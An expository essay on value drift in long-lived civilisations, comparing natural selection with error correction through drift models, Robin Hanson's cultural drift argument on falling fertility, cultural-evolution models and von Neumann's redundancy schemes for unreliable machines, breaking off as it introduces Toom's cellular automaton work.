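# Error correction and redundancy as safeguards against irreversible value drift in long-lived civilisations

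## What selection does and what error correction does

Value drift is change that builds up in the aims of a person, culture or machine without anyone having chosen it for good reasons. Parents pass on slightly different priorities from the ones they learned, officials reinterpret a founding document to deal with a new problem, and translators settle for near synonyms. One such change rarely matters, but a civilisation that lasts a million years passes on its values about 40,000 times, at 25 years to a generation, and small changes can add up to something its founders would not recognise. The essay *The future of values* argues that if change merely continues at the pace of the last few thousand years, the values of the distant future will look as strange to us as ours would to people in the distant past.

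Changes that people argue for and adopt for good reasons are not drift, however large. The serious worry is irreversible drift, which nobody can undo, either because no trace of the earlier values survives or because nobody able to restore them still wants to. In the second case, a written moral code can survive in a library for centuries after anyone last wanted to live by it.

In the past, selection removed some drift without anyone intending it. Selection is the change in a population that occurs when some variants survive or multiply more than others and pass on their traits. A village whose customs had drifted too far from what it needed to survive starved or lost its land to its neighbours, and its customs disappeared. A trait is adaptive if it helps its lineage, culture or system persist and multiply. Calling a trait adaptive does not imply moral approval, since a custom of raiding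 weaker neighbours may be highly adaptive.

Error correction is any process that compares a present state with a reference and moves the state back towards it. The reference may be a stored copy, a rule or a measured outcome. A proofreader uses the author's manuscript, and a thermostat uses the temperature set on its dial. Redundancy, which means keeping more copies or parallel parts than a system needs, often provides something to compare against. Comparing two copies of a law can show that one of them has changed, and a third copy gives some ground for saying which. Redundancy corrects errors only if somebody compares the copies and acts on the difference.

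Selection removes deviations, as error correction does, but it discards a copy along with its bearer instead of repairing the copy. It also keeps no record of the earlier state, so the variant that multiplies fastest becomes the standard, even if the founders would have called it an error.

### The arithmetic of selection

Natural selection does not need genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) calls the explanation "substrate-neutral" because it applies wherever things in one generation give rise to similar things in the next and the features they pass on affect how many successors they leave. Whether cultures fit that description well is disputed. The entry discusses an objection from Fracchia and Lewontin, who hold that culture has no real counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. If they are right, selection never did much to keep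 human values in order, and there is less of its work to replace than people worried about value drift assume.

Where selection does operate, an equation due to the population geneticist George Price gives its effect. In its simplest form it reads:

change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait

Relative fitness is the number of successors a variant leaves, divided by the average number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, take each variant's deviation from the average on one quantity, multiply it by the deviation on the other, and average the products. Suppose 300 villages differ in how much grain they hold in reserve, and the better-stocked ones survive famines and found more daughter villages:

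| Months of grain stored | Villages now | Daughter villages | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The average village stores 2 months of grain. The products of the deviations are (−0.2)(−1) = 0.2 for the first group, 0 for the second and (0.2)(1) = 0.2 for the third. Their average is about 0.13, so the next generation should store about 2.13 months on average. Counting the daughter villages directly gives the same answer, because the 300 villages store 640 months of grain in total.

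The equation uses relative fitness, which limits what selection can do. Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that a custom that rescues every village equally does not spread, because the villages that have it gain no advantage over the others. Selection also cannot act on values that are uniform across a civilisation. If all 300 villages stored exactly two months of food, for example, the covariance would be zero no matter how many of them famine destroyed.

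The simple form also assumes perfect copying. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the longer version, which adds a second term for the average difference between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its reproductive success. If every daughter village stores 0.2 months less than its parent because saving is tedious, the average changes by 0.13 − 0.2, or about −0.07 months, so saving declines even though selection favours it.

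Harris then treats fitness itself as the trait. Without mutation, average fitness can only rise or stay level. With appreciable mutation, it can fall, and a population may even end up on a low, broad fitness peak rather than a high, narrow one, because mutation keeps moving descendants off the narrow peak. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. So to judge whether values will stay adaptive, we need to know how strong selection is relative to the errors it works against, not just that it is present.

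Building or maintaining anything complicated takes selection over many generations, and Yudkowsky lists the conditions that must persist throughout. Replicating things must vary substantially in their characteristics and in how fast they reproduce. The characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction, and offspring must inherit them accurately over long stretches of time. New individuals must frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population. DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread. The visible stars are a biased sample because short-lived stars disappear, but stars do not meet the inheritance condition at all, since none passes its longevity on to another.

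### Drift with and without a restoring force

A simple model illustrates what correction can achieve, though its numbers describe no actual civilisation. In the model, a single number represents one value, such as the weight a culture gives to the welfare of strangers. Each time the culture passes the value on, copying adds a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors are independent and have no preferred direction.

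With no correction, the variances of the errors add up, so after n steps the spread is

σ√n

where "spread" means the standard deviation across many parallel histories that all began at the same point. For σ = 1 and n = 10,000 the spread is 100. It never stops growing.

Now let some process remove a share c of the deviation at every step. Each step multiplies the old variance by (1 − c)² and adds σ². The two effects balance when the spread reaches

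σ/√(2c − c²)

For c = 0.1, the spread levels off at about 2.3. It gets close to that after some twenty steps and is still there after 10,000 steps or 10 million. Even weak correction makes a large difference. Removing 1% of the deviation at each step holds the spread to about 7, and removing 0.1% holds it to about 22.

Interruptions need not cause permanent drift either. If correction at c = 0.1 lapses for 1,000 steps, the spread grows to about 32. Once correction resumes, fifty steps remove nearly all trace of the lapse, provided the reference has survived. If the reference is itself a copy of a copy, and picks up errors a hundredth the size of the ordinary ones, correction slows the drift a hundredfold but does not stop it. The reference will have drifted by about 1 after 10,000 steps and by about 10 after a million, and the corrected value will have drifted with it.

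The formula does not depend on what causes the pull. Biologists use a continuous version of this model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* describes as random motion with a "restoring force" that prevents unbounded movement. Many biologists take a good fit as a sign of stabilising selection, meaning selection against extremes. *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models* rejects that interpretation as inaccurate and misleading. If a trait stays near one level, something is holding it there, but that need not be selection.

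Culture can also stay stable because people who take up a cultural item tend to change it in the same direction. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) call this convergent transformation in *Culture without copying or selection*. For example, Hawaiian speakers who borrow an English word turn its b and f into p and its r into l, because Hawaiian lacks the English sounds. In the simplest version of their model, the researchers scattered 100 items over a square and replaced all of them at every step. Each new item started from a randomly chosen old one and landed some distance away, usually nearer the centre. The items still gathered in one place and stayed there, although every old item was equally likely to be chosen and none was copied faithfully. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that faithful copying and selection can each cause stability but that neither is necessary for it. They add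 that the common direction need not be adaptive. This matters for values because a pull towards whatever people find easiest to remember or live with would hold a moral code steady in a form its founders never chose.

Stone tools are the best long record of the problem. Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, asked 200 people, in 20 chains of ten, to resize a picture of a handaxe on a tablet until it matched the previous person's. The copying error had a standard deviation of about 3.4 per cent, and the chains drifted apart at about the rate that pure accumulation of error predicts. The researchers also examined measurements of 2,601 real handaxes spanning 1.2 million years, or some 60,000 generations. The lengths of the real tools vary by about 30 per cent around their average, a spread that uncorrected copying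 would exceed in fewer than 200 generations.

So something kept handaxes near a stable size. By the formula above, a weak pull of about two-thirds of one per cent per generation would be enough to keep errors of 3.4 per cent within a spread of 30 per cent. The cause is still unknown. Kempe and colleagues suggest selection among designs for tools that fit the hand, a form of drift that stabilises variation, or simply that each maker learned a convenient size by using the tool. In that last case the maker's own hand served as the reference, and the size could stay stable without any lineage of toolmakers dying out. Some archaeologists, whose case *The acheulean handaxe* sets out, think the behaviour was partly genetic, which would give selection a role again. Handaxes are also an easy case, because anyone who picks up a bad one can feel that it is bad, while errors in most values take longer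 to notice.

### When the best value moves

So far the reference has been fixed, and success has meant staying near it. But circumstances change, and a value that once served a society well may come to serve it badly. In the model, the most adaptive value now moves by 0.05 in the same direction at every step.

A corrector that follows the moving target falls behind at first. As the gap widens, each correction grows, until it equals the target's own movement. The gap then stays at

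0.05/c

which is 0.5 for c = 0.1. A corrector that returns the value to its original setting is 500 behind after 10,000 steps. A culture with no corrector at all is also 500 behind on average, give or take 100. Measured by fit to the world, then, ten thousand steps of faithful preservation have gained almost nothing over neglect.

Preserving a value and keeping it suited to the world therefore require different references. A stored copy is enough for preservation, but adaptation requires measuring how things are going, and measurements contain errors. If each reading of the target has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, that noise raises the spread of a corrector with c = 0.1 from 2.3 to about 3.2. A more serious problem is that a tracker follows whatever it measures. A society that adjusts its values to maximise its population will end up with values that maximise population,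 and it may give up everything it wanted the population for.

Selection is a tracker of this kind. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) review in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a population under selection follows a steadily moving optimum at a constant distance, as the corrector does. If the optimum moves faster than some critical rate, the distance grows so large that even the best-placed individuals leave too few offspring, and the population dies out. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* computes the largest lag a population can survive as the critical rate of change divided by the strength of selection.

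Selection appears able to keep up with only slow change. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated almost 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species. Only about 5 per cent kept up with their moving optimum for the full 240,000 generations, and half were extinct within 141 generations. They estimated that the sustainable pace is no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a trait's standard deviation per generation. Cultures can change much faster than genes, but these figures are still a fair standard for judging a substitute for selection, which does not have to track the world perfectly because selection never has.

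A civilisation may also be able to divide the two jobs by holding an aim fixed and letting its methods change. The villages might keep the aim that nobody should starve, but revise the size of the grain store whenever the climate shifts. A fixed reference for the aim then does no harm unless the aim itself becomes a handicap. The danger of fixing an aim is lock-in, in which certain values or institutions are so well protected that they persist for an extremely long time, even if they were mistaken from the start.

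### Two claims about replacing evolution

The statement that nothing can replace evolution contains two claims, and people who make it often have only one of them in mind.

The indispensability claim holds that only selection can keep values adaptive over the long run. On this view, a civilisation that has escaped selection should be alarmed, because its values will drift or fail to keep up with changing conditions, and nothing else will correct them. The economist Robin Hanson expresses this fear about present-day world culture in *Our Big Oops*, but he allows that some other process might in principle replace selection, though this would require very radical change.

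The inescapability claim holds that no corrector can stop selection from eventually reshaping a system's values, even if the civilisation wants to be rid of selection. Yudkowsky quotes an early version from Perry Metzger, who said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution is "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because there is selection pressure as long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety, has made a related argument about machines that rebuild their own parts.

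The claim that selection is indispensable for keeping values adaptive and the claim that it is inescapable are logically independent. A single civilisation with no rivals and one set of perfectly copied values would escape selection, because there would be no variants to select among. But if it had no means of measuring the changing world around it, its values would grow steadily less suited to that world and eventually destroy it. Selection is indispensable in this case but not inescapable. In a second case, a thousand colonies each have institutions that measure results and adjust the colony's values well. No colony needs to perish for values to stay adaptive, so selection is dispensable. But running the institutions takes resources, and colonies that devote fewer resources to them grow a little faster. After enough generations, most colonies descend from these faster-growing ones, so selection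 has reshaped the population even though it was not needed to keep values adaptive.

The claims also fail for different reasons. One working tracker that keeps values adaptive over the long run, without the death of those who hold the wrong ones, would refute indispensability. The strongest candidate on paper comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve highly nuanced specifications of values. According to its summary, institutions built on such systems could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years. Their aim would stay fixed while their methods adapted, which is the division of labour described above. Hanson would reply that "maladaptive lineages go away", and some aims may indeed be such a handicap that no cleverness about methods can make up for them. How much that matters depends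 on the competition. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that evolution depends on relative fitness and survival on absolute fitness. A civilisation with rivals has to keep pace with them, while one without rivals only has to replace itself, which is much easier to do with an unusual aim.

Whether selection makes value drift inescapable depends on how strong selection is and how strong correction is. Yudkowsky answers Metzger by asking how much selection pressure there is, since limited resources and competing replicators are not enough for cumulative selection. In the drift model, suppose selection pushes the value by 0.05 per step while a corrector with c = 0.1 pulls it back toward a fixed reference. The value settles 0.5 away from the reference, however long the pressure lasts. At this pressure, selection can move the value further only by weakening the corrector or altering the reference. If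 c falls to 0.001, the value settles 50 away. A convincing argument for inescapability must therefore show that selection damages the machinery of correction faster than anyone can repair it.

Any proposed substitute for selection therefore raises three questions. The first is what reference it corrects values against. A stored text can preserve a value, but keeping that value suited to a changing world requires some measure of results. The second is how errors are detected. A badly sized handaxe hurts the hand at once, but a society may hold a mistaken value for centuries before anything goes visibly wrong, and a deviation that nobody detects goes uncorrected. The third is what maintains the corrector, since courts, archives and error-checking programs all decay, and their keepers' values drift too. A second corrector may monitor the first, or several may check one another, but if correctors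 stay reliable only because societies with bad ones collapse, the system still depends on selection.

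## Modern world culture, where selection has weakened

Robin Hanson thinks that one civilisation has already escaped most of the selection that once disciplined its values, and that it is our own. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car on a winding road. Whether the car stays on the road depends on its speed, the sharpness of the bends, and how quickly and accurately the driver sees and steers. None of these has to be perfect, but if they get bad enough together, the car runs off the road. A culture, he argues, stays adaptive only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection pressure on them, relative to how fast their environment changes and how fast they change from within. He thinks all four conditions were favourable three hundred years ago and have since worsened:

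| Condition | Three centuries ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one elite world culture |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Health, wealth and peace, so that cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in the environment | World population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
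| Change within cultures | Peasants resisted new customs | Activists become heroes by changing norms |

The loss of variety matters as much as the loss of danger, because selection cannot act on values that everyone shares. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* illustrates how far policies have converged with the philosopher William MacAskill's observation that no country allowed trials that would have deliberately exposed volunteers to Covid-19 to test the vaccines developed in early 2020. Some of Hanson's readers reply that elites were about as uniform in the late nineteenth century and then split apart, and that the internet is now producing new subcultures. Hanson answers that recent cultural differences are much shallower than those of long ago. Another reader adds that members of online subcultures still live under the same laws.

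Hanson's concern is with "culture", by which he means the norms and values that individuals cannot easily change alone, such as the age at which people marry or the achievements that earn respect. For selection to test such a norm, a whole community has to adopt it and then grow or shrink as a result. Technology and business methods, in his view, are still improving at record rates because one person or firm can try something new and others can see how it turns out.

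Activists within a culture propose rival values, and most of their proposals fail. Hanson doubts that this competition can substitute for selection among whole cultures, because a proposal wins by appealing to people now alive, whether or not it helps the culture survive for generations. For example, a reformer might persuade a village that stores three months of grain to spend one month's reserve on a yearly feast. The feast would be popular at once, but the mistake might not become clear until a famine sixty years later. Choosing among activists would be a good proxy for cultural selection only if people had inherited habits of choice that happen to favour whatever helps a culture last. Hanson allows that past selection may have produced such habits without anyone noticing, but he knows of no evidence for them.

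In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson uses "drift" for any change that neither follows a programme built by earlier selection nor results from selection now. Vallinder uses "cultural drift" more narrowly, for random fluctuations in how common a trait is, which matter mainly in small populations. If value drift means change that nobody chose for good reasons, the abolition of slavery was not drift, but Hanson would count it as drift unless some inherited programme or selection among cultures had produced it. Some of what he calls drift is therefore what other people call moral progress. A reader of his post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether anyone would be better off today if culture had frozen in 1500. The question shows that stopping all drift in Hanson's sense would also prevent morally good changes, though it does not refute him, since a change can be both good and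 maladaptive.

Hanson uses companies as evidence because their cultures are small enough to observe. Managers can hire and fire, and can make a lot of money by keeping a firm's culture healthy, yet he thinks these cultures usually decay. Nobody has comparable power over a civilisation's values, or as strong a motive to look after them. He also suspects that people now copy culture less accurately, because they rely less on specific rituals and more on general principles. A child can learn a ritual by watching it, but has to infer a principle such as fairness from examples, and different children infer different things. Hanson adds that drift might have been worse without the move to general principles, because specific rules go out of date sooner when the world changes quickly.

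He thinks no proven replacement for natural selection of culture exists now, but he does not rule one out. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that people could either replace selection with some other process or restore variety and selection pressure, perhaps even by reviving poverty, war and disease, which he regards as an obviously severe drawback. In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?*, he answers the title's question "in principle yes", citing sacred texts and formal grammars as precedents. He says the main obstacle is that people in present-day culture do not want to lock in its norms. He has also proposed forms of government that would steer culture deliberately.

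### What falling fertility shows

Hanson finds maladaptation most plausible in fertility. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, overly complex laws, and overspending on education and medicine, but these are weaker evidence because a society with such laws and medical spending can still outgrow its neighbours.

A population with no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to hold steady. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries were below 2.1. South Korea's rate was about 0.75. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay on Hanson's argument, cites UN projections that world population will peak around 2080 and then slowly decline.

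Of the items on Hanson's list, births come closest to measuring adaptiveness directly, because fitness is a count of successors. A culture whose birth rate stayed below replacement for centuries would run out of people if nobody joined from outside. The figures also show that wealth and peace do not guarantee replacement, and anyone relying on modern institutions to keep values adaptive has to explain why.

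The figures cannot show why births have fallen. Contraception, longer schooling and the cost of city housing have changed the circumstances in which people decide whether to have children, so births could fall even if nobody's values had changed. Values that once produced large families would then be failing to adapt to a new environment rather than drifting, although either failure can make a culture maladaptive. Hanson puts more weight on status. People copy those whom their society admires, and he thinks the marks of success that earn admiration have drifted away from anything that helps a lineage last.

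A culture's fitness depends on more than its birth rate. Medieval cities had more deaths than births, yet they lasted and even grew because people kept arriving from the countryside. A culture can likewise survive by recruiting people born into other cultures. Vallinder, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, lists five ways in which groups compete: violent conflict, differences in survival under hard conditions, migration, fertility, and the copying of successful groups. Peace and wealth have weakened the first two. Migration and copying do not require anyone to die, and both still operate. Hanson accepts that cultures have copied more successful ones on a large scale, but he calls differential fertility the main selection pressure that remains. He is right only if people now choose whom to copy and where to move for reasons that have little to do with a culture's long-term survival,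 and birth rates alone are not enough to establish that they do.

### The prediction about insular groups

If selection now works mainly through fertility, groups that have many children and retain them as members will eventually make up most of the population. Hanson's examples are the Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews. He says both have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would need a little over 14 doublings, or about 286 years, to reach 8 billion.

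Hanson's precedent is the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire. Vallinder cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimates that the number of Christians grew from 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, which is about 40 per cent per decade, or a doubling every 21 years. Hanson expects the new majority to become rich, peaceful and uniform, and then to drift, as the old one did. He admits that this projection is naive and not very likely, but considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

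The projection depends heavily on how many children stay in the group. Doubling every twenty years means that each 25-year generation is about 2.4 times as large as the last. If women have six children each, and early deaths are ignored, the group must keep about four children in five to grow that fast. If it keeps only one in three, it stops growing. Vallinder cites a later assessment suggesting that growth may already be slowing for some high-fertility religious groups. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* expects some of the Amish to rediscover liberal values as their numbers grow, split off, and eventually form a majority much like today's. Hanson expects a similar loosening only after the insular groups dominate, but if it starts when they make up a tenth of the world's population, they will never become dominant.

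If the projection comes true, selection would still have been acting on world culture, but slowly. It would eliminate this lineage over several centuries, much as famine once eliminated a village in a single winter.

Hanson also predicts that innovation will nearly stop as population falls, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this the weakest part of his argument. He relies on economic models in which the rate of innovation depends on the number of people. The economist Charles Jones, whose paper Hanson cites, writes that its results are not a forecast. In an interview quoted in the essay, the anthropologist Robert Boyd says that specialised institutions have made scientific progress less dependent on population, and that he would worry more if humanity were down to 100,000 people. Hanson replies that Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. He grants that cheap human-level AI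 could replace the missing workers, but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt looks weak now that AI systems do a growing share of research, although economic growth sustained by AI would not stop values from drifting.

### Whether selection ever tuned values

Hanson's comparison assumes that selection used to keep cultures adaptive. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, doubts this in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He argues that most large cultures have lasted for millennia, so few have died out, which gives selection among them little to act on. Each culture also contains thousands of practices, and its survival depends only loosely on any one of them. He compares the problem to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions, and the outcome doesn't show which were bad. Meanwhile,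 fashions, neighbours and new technologies keep altering the practices, so the little selection there is removes new errors instead of building improvements.

Branwen points to folk medicine, which varies across districts and centuries. He thinks it hardly ever worked beyond simple treatments such as setting bones. He makes a partial exception for farming, because farmers see results every year, the causes are fairly simple, and a bad harvest threatens the whole group. Even so, the far higher yields of the Industrial Revolution show how much farmers using traditional methods had missed.

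If Branwen is right, people have lost less than Hanson fears, because most inherited values were never finely adjusted. But the two are partly talking about different units, since Branwen has large cultures in mind, while Hanson means peasant communities, which were far more numerous and lived close to subsistence. Branwen also allows that selection can preserve a few universal features with large effects on fitness. Norms about having children are surely among them, since a custom that halves births shrinks a village within a generation. So his critique applies least to these norms, the example Hanson relies on most. Single norms also seem to have mattered at times. Vallinder reports Stark's argument that the Christian duty to care for the sick gave Christians higher survival rates in two Roman plagues.

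In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) used three models to examine the mathematics behind the claim that culture changes too fast for selection to improve it. In the first, learners feel a pull towards ideas that are easy to think. They see the moon either as a conscious being or as a rock, and anyone who meets a mixture of the two views moves quickly towards one or the other. Once everyone is close to one of these views, a slight tendency to imitate people who hold one of them determines which view prevails. Selection therefore still matters when the psychological pull is strong, provided the pull leads to more than one view.

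In the second model, a learner misreads another person's belief one time in five. If each learner copies one person, a belief that everyone holds falls to 80 per cent after one round of copying, 68 per cent after two and about 54 per cent after five, and eventually approaches an even split. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them, about two of the ten readings will be wrong, but the majority will usually be right, and the population's error falls to about 2 per cent. The redundant observations correct errors by using the majority as the reference. This protects harmful customs as firmly as useful ones, although Henrich and Boyd found that a belief whose holders are twice as successful can still spread if learners also favour successful people.

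A majority vote reliably corrects errors only if the errors are independent. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson notes that many people now absorb their values from the same films, songs and historical events. If ten people took their idea of courage from the same film, their agreement should count as closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

The third model concerns skills such as making canoes. All N learners try to copy the most skilled person, and they usually do worse. The typical copy falls short by α, while β measures how widely the copies vary. The average skill then changes at each step by

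−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill rises if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), because in a large enough group some lucky copy exceeds the original and becomes the next model. If α is five times β, about 84 learners are enough. If it is ten times β, the group needs more than 12,000. Henrich has used the same reasoning to explain why technology in Tasmania declined over the last 8,000 years after the population dropped.

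Henrich and Boyd thus refute the claim that inaccurate copying rules out adaptive cultural evolution. They do not refute Hanson, because their third model assumes that every learner can tell who is most skilled. Learners can see whose canoe floats, but they cannot see which attitude to marriage will serve a society best over two hundred years, so they cannot tell whom to copy. Henrich and Boyd themselves doubt that adaptation accumulates in domains where copies are much worse than the original and vary little, and they give some religious beliefs as an example. Their results fit Hanson's view that the world's tools improve while its values drift.

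Other researchers deny that cultural adaptation depends entirely on selection. Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, argues that we can explain how customs come to suit their circumstances without appealing to selection among cultural variants. Boyd and Efferson hold that deliberate choice is quite important alongside blind selection. They also think that evolution has made humans prone to exhaust their resources for short-term gain, and that people should use policy to evade evolution's effects. A society can develop a vaccine, for example, instead of being destroyed by an epidemic and replaced by more careful neighbours. Deliberate choice is a good answer where people notice a harm and can trace its cause, but a weaker one for the norms that worry Hanson, whose harms appear after a century.

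### Random drift or a steady push

Some critics accept that modern values have become maladaptive but reject drift as the explanation, noting that science, mathematics and technology have also changed enormously without becoming maladaptive. Ideas in those fields usually spread because they are useful to the people who adopt them, whereas a value can spread even when it disadvantages the people who hold it. An ideal that leads people to spend their lives teaching and campaigning instead of raising children may reach more people than one that fills their time with family life. On this view, selection has not weakened but now acts mostly on ideas, which can pass quickly between strangers, and it favours those that spread best, whatever their effect on birth rates.

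Hanson replies that drift need not be random, since a leaf drifts in a stream that flows one way. He also expects some predictable drift, as people who no longer face famine and war return to the leisure, promiscuity and weaker religion that he associates with foragers. But whether drift is random or directed affects how fast values move, because over many generations even a weak steady push carries a value further than random errors do. It also affects the remedy, because more accurate copying reduces random error but helps a harmful idea spread if people find it attractive. To counter such an idea, a society would need to recognise its appeal and resist it.

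It is hard to tell from present evidence whether random drift or a common push explains the trend in birth rates. If there were thousands of independent cultures, random drift would raise birth rates in some and lower them in others, while a common push would move them all the same way. But a single world culture provides only one history, in which random drift can look like a steady trend for a long time.

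### Why care whether values are adaptive

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked as it always did, and humanity survives. The losses Hanson mentions, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. The post concludes that Hanson could say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad, without a theory of cultural evolution.

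Hanson answered in the comments that he does mean losses by our own standards. Romans who loved their culture, he argued, had reason to prevent its replacement by a Christian one, and the theory is meant to help people see a threat that is hard to notice from inside. He added that the fall of a world-spanning culture would be widely destructive. More generally, he replied that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants must want those descendants to exist.

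If a person pursues very long-term goals through a lineage, they cannot ignore its survival. This does not apply to someone whose concern stops at their grandchildren. The lineage has to last, but it need not multiply as fast as possible.

Values can also outlive the lineages that held them. Latin and the classical heritage helped unite European scholars more than a thousand years after Christianity became dominant in the Roman Empire. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* observes that many open-minded people descend from insular, high-fertility groups, and suggests that something like monasteries might preserve a tradition of truth-seeking through a dark age. Hanson's reply applies much better to values that parents pass to their children than to those that strangers can learn from a book.

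The hardest case is a value that itself makes a society less likely to survive. If personal freedom lowers birth rates below replacement and only restricting freedom can raise them, a free society must either shrink or become less free, and a lineage that survives by giving up freedom has not preserved that value. Some people would rather have a good culture for five hundred years than a bad one for fifty thousand, and Hanson's argument does not show that they are mistaken. But nobody has shown that a society must choose between freedom and survival. It might make children much easier to raise without restricting anyone's choices, and it could try that long before it had to consider giving up its values.

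## Unreliable machines that keep a stored state

If selection among whole cultures has weakened, something else must hold values steady. Whether anything could is unclear, because every archive, court and human memory that stores them can fail. Mathematicians have settled a much simpler version of the problem, in which a machine must preserve a single yes or no while its parts fail at random. The parts don't reproduce, so selection cannot explain any success the machine has.

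The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether engineers could build a reliable machine entirely from unreliable parts. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. His first example was the smallest possible memory, a part that feeds its own signal back to itself at every cycle and so stores one bit. If the part gets the signal wrong with probability ε at each cycle, the chance that the bit is still right after s cycles is

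½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

For ε = 1%, the bit is right 57% of the time after 100 cycles and about 50% of the time after 500.

### Voting among copies

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies and accept whatever at least two of them report. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

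3p² − 2p³

so an error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent. The gain disappears as p approaches one half. Beyond that point voting does harm, because copies that are each wrong 60 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority 65 per cent of the time.

The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it reports the opposite of the true majority with probability ε, the error after the vote is

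ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

A memory has to vote again and again, with the results of one round serving as the copies for the next. The table follows the error from a poor start, in which 30 per cent of the copies are wrong:

| Rounds of voting | Voter fails 1% of the time | Voter fails 8% of the time | Voter fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 14% | 40% |
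| 10 | 1.0% | 11% | 44% |

The error comes to rest where a round of voting leaves it unchanged. One half is always such a level. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short derivation of the others, which solve the equation

(1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε = 0

This equation has two distinct real solutions only if ε is below 1/6. The lower solution is roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small, and any error rate that starts below one half moves towards it and stays there. If ε is 1/6 or more, the only steady error rate is one half, and the bit is eventually lost however accurate the copies were at the start.

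The change at a failure rate of 1/6 is abrupt. A voter that fails 15 per cent of the time holds the error at 31 per cent indefinitely, while one that fails 17 per cent of the time preserves nothing. In the drift model with a fixed reference, even very weak correction kept the spread within bounds. Here the copies have only one another as a reference, so if correction is too weak, the reference itself decays.

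A majority vote among more copies can tolerate a higher error rate in the voting components. By Sun's formula, the limit rises from 1/6 for three copies to about 32 per cent for eleven and 44 per cent for 101, and it approaches one half as the number of copies grows. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes such limits as tight for two-valued signals, meaning that they are actual limits rather than cautious estimates. Adding copies cannot make a single output more reliable than the part that delivers it.

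Calculating reliably is harder than storing reliably, because an operation that combines different signals also combines their errors. Von Neumann proved that a machine can carry out any calculation reliably if its parts fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, but his construction roughly triples the number of parts for each further step in a chain of operations. Twenty steps would take about 3.5 billion parts, and he called the method impractical.

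Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, sends each message along a bundle of many lines. The bundle counts as a yes if at least 93 per cent of its lines carry the signal and as a no if at most 7 per cent do. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the lines and, in the simplest version, takes a majority vote within each group of three. The shuffle matters because three lines that have just split off from one line always carry the same error, so a vote among them would correct nothing. With parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, an operation malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time if bundles have 1,000 lines, and about three times in ten billion if they have 10,000. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors.

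### Toom's rule

A circuit of this kind is still not a lasting memory. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, point out that each part of the circuit acts only once in a calculation, whereas a memory must keep correcting itself with the same parts. The shuffling also needs wires between distant places.

A cellular automaton has neither feature. It is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At every tick of a common clock, each cell takes a new state that depends on its own state and those of a few neighbours. The rule is the same for every cell at every tick. In a noisy automaton, a cell sometimes takes a different state from the one the rule prescribes.

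In *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, Gács (2023) recounts how a group of mathematicians in Moscow began to study noisy automata in the early 1960s. For some years they considered the conjecture that every automaton in which any error is possible must eventually reach states that no longer depend on its starting state. Toom, a member of the group, refuted the conjecture in the 1970s.

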